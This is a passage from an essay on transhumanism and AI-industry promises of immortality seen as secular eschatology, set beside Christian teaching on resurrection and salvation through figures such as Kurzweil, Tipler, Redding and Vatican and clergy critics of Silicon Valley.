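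That idea struck the American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn when she read a book by Ray Kurzweil. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, she recalls noticing that Kurzweil, like the theologians at her Bible school, had a story about the whole of history. He divided evolution into epochs and placed the present in the fifth, when human intelligence begins to merge with technology. His account is the clearest example of a secular eschatology, a non-religious account of the future that has the same shape as Christian teaching about the last things.

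Cryonic revival resembles the resurrection, and an enhanced body that never ages resembles the imperishable one that Paul describes. The singularity, Kurzweil's name for the point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that human life changes beyond recognition, resembles the new creation, in which God remakes the world. Tallis, who writes in *Technoimmortalization* as one of "we godless ones", also describes the promise of technological immortality as a promise of salvation. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, has described AI enthusiasts who laugh at the idea that religion could teach them anything while they talk about prophets and the apocalypse. She tells Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that they take some comfort in addressing the big questions while ignoring religious people's answers.

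The likeness has limits. Most transhumanists can offer nothing to people who are already dead, apart from the few who were frozen, but the resurrection is for the dead. Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father is a rather touching exception. Nobody in Kurzweil's story needs forgiveness either, whereas Fraser's account of salvation ends with it.

Christians usually describe the main difference as one between gift and achievement. God raises the dead, who cannot raise themselves, whereas transhumanists intend to overcome death by their own efforts. Genealogies of Modernity treats transhumanism as above all an attempt at autonomy and quotes Kurzweil's promise that "our mortality will be in our own hands". If autonomy is the aim, Fraser's complaint about people who try to fix themselves applies very well here.

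But it's a strange description of what would happen, because Kurzweil's mortality would be in the hands of doctors, engineers and whoever kept the power on. Someone in a cryonics tank is helpless and depends entirely on the goodwill of strangers who may not have been born yet. If they did revive her, she would have good reason to call it a gift, even though she had paid a fee. A theologian can consistently reply that grace is a gift from God and that no gift from other people ends an estrangement from him. But then the disagreement is about whether there is a God to be estranged from, rather than about autonomy, and Fraser and most transhumanists would disagree about that anyway.

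Secular transhumanists have a simpler reply to the comparison, that a prediction can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis, but he was wrong about it. Whether scientists can stop ageing depends on cell biology, not on Kurzweil's resemblance to a Bible-school teacher. The resemblance does give people a reason to check their confidence. People will readily believe a new version of a story that comforted others for two thousand years, so the number of believers is weak evidence that it's true.

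### Christians who want longer lives

Some Christians think the two hopes belong together. Micah Redding, who runs the Christian Transhumanist Association, made this case on 21 May 2018 in an edition of the BBC World Service's The Why Factor about people who seek immortality. According to the association's *BBC — Immortality, The Why Factor*, he spoke for two minutes on how the resurrection of Christ bears on "our pursuit of life, radical longevity, and healing". The association's members affirm that Christ calls people to take part in God's renewal of creation, and they count death, illness and hunger among the things to work against.

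This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a Christian should simply accept death. Jesus healed the sick without telling them to make peace with their limits, and Fraser used those healings in 2002 to explain what salvation means. Redding can also quote Paul, who calls death the last enemy in the same chapter from which Fraser took his line about its sting. If God works through doctors, as most Christians believe, a treatment for ageing could be both a human achievement and a gift from God.

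The reply has a limit, because healing has never been the same as eternal life. In John's Gospel Jesus brings Lazarus back from the tomb, but Lazarus presumably died again later. A Christian who lived for 2,000 years would be in the same position, only for longer, and would still need whatever Fraser's old boss had. But Fraser's account of eternal life doesn't rule out living that long, and someone could spend all those years looking after other people.

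The association's list of guests includes N. T. Wright, a former Bishop of Durham who has long argued that Christians hope for new bodies, not an escape from bodies, and Frank Tipler, an American physicist with a much stranger proposal. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler predicted that the universe would one day collapse and that intelligent life would have spread throughout it by then. Life could steer the collapse to obtain unlimited energy and carry out infinitely many computations before the end, so time would seem endless from the inside. Its computers could then simulate every human being who had ever lived. Tipler called this final state the Omega Point, a name he borrowed from Teilhard, and said that it was God.

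Most theologians found this outrageous, though the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg took it seriously. Yet Tipler is more orthodox in some ways than many of the people who laughed at him. In his scheme, no soul survives between death and revival. The dead return as embodied people, and they do nothing to earn it, since the beings who revive them act out of love. A churchgoer who thinks that souls go straight to heaven and have no further need of a body is closer to Plato than Tipler is.

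Tipler is much less orthodox about God, since the God of the creeds does not need creatures to steer a collapsing universe for him. It's also doubtful that a perfect simulation of a dead woman would be that woman, for the same reasons people doubt mind uploading. And Tipler's theory needs the universe to collapse, but in 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. He answered that life would find a way to reverse this, which very few physicists believe.

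### Clergy and the AI companies

Recent Christian argument about these hopes has moved towards AI, since the people building it now make some of the largest promises. In January 2025 the Vatican warned in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI, that putting something humans have made in the place of God is idolatry. Bryan Johnson, a tech entrepreneur known for trying to stop his own body ageing, makes the kind of claim these critics object to. In *The Vatican's AI Battle*, a radio documentary from Heart and Soul, he says that by building superintelligent AI humanity may be building God.

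A clergyman in the same programme, who regularly attends meetings between clergy and technology leaders, hears something quasi-religious in Silicon Valley's claims to end suffering and death. He hopes AI can help people flourish, but he worries because he sees in his pastoral work that it can devalue "caring and sacrificing for the good of others". This is very close to Fraser's concern about sacrificial love. In one respect it's a better argument, because it is about something machines may already be doing and doesn't depend on anyone becoming immortal.

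Two writers have sharpened the religious complaint. Sargeant (2026), in *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, accuses the industry of wanting AI both to humiliate human beings and to build God, and prefers an alternative she finds in Pope Leo. Her title pairs pride with fear, much as Fraser does when he finds anxiety behind the wish for more time. *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, a column in The Christian Century, names the environment and workers among the sacrifices. Fraser has reason to agree with this criticism, because he admires people who sacrifice themselves but learnt from Girard to distrust anyone who sacrifices somebody else.

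Fraser himself seems to have said little about AI. The Moral Maze, on which he is one of several rotating panellists, debated on 29 March 2023 whether AI might be the end of humanity or the next evolutionary step, but the University of Edinburgh's *BBC Scotland Afternoon Show* (2023) does not mention him. Aleem Maqbool, not Fraser, presented BBC Radio 4's *fAIth*, the Beyond Belief episode of May 2023 about robot priests and chatbots that recite prayers. The nearest Fraser has come is probably an episode he presented on 21 October 2025 about the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the left half of the brain is geared towards control and acquisition and has come to dominate modern society. This theory would plausibly interest someone who worries about a "striving for omnipotence", but presenting a programme about it doesn't commit Fraser to it.

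A Christian writing about Johnson in Seen & Unseen doesn't share Fraser's suspicion of fear. The writer grants that the fear of death explains much of the de-ageing movement, but objects that people can fear a loss only if they have something good to lose, and thinks of someone they love who will one day "sit in the front row at my funeral". Fraser's frightened young parishioners, alone in their flats, may have been afraid for nearly the opposite reason, because they couldn't see what their lives were for.
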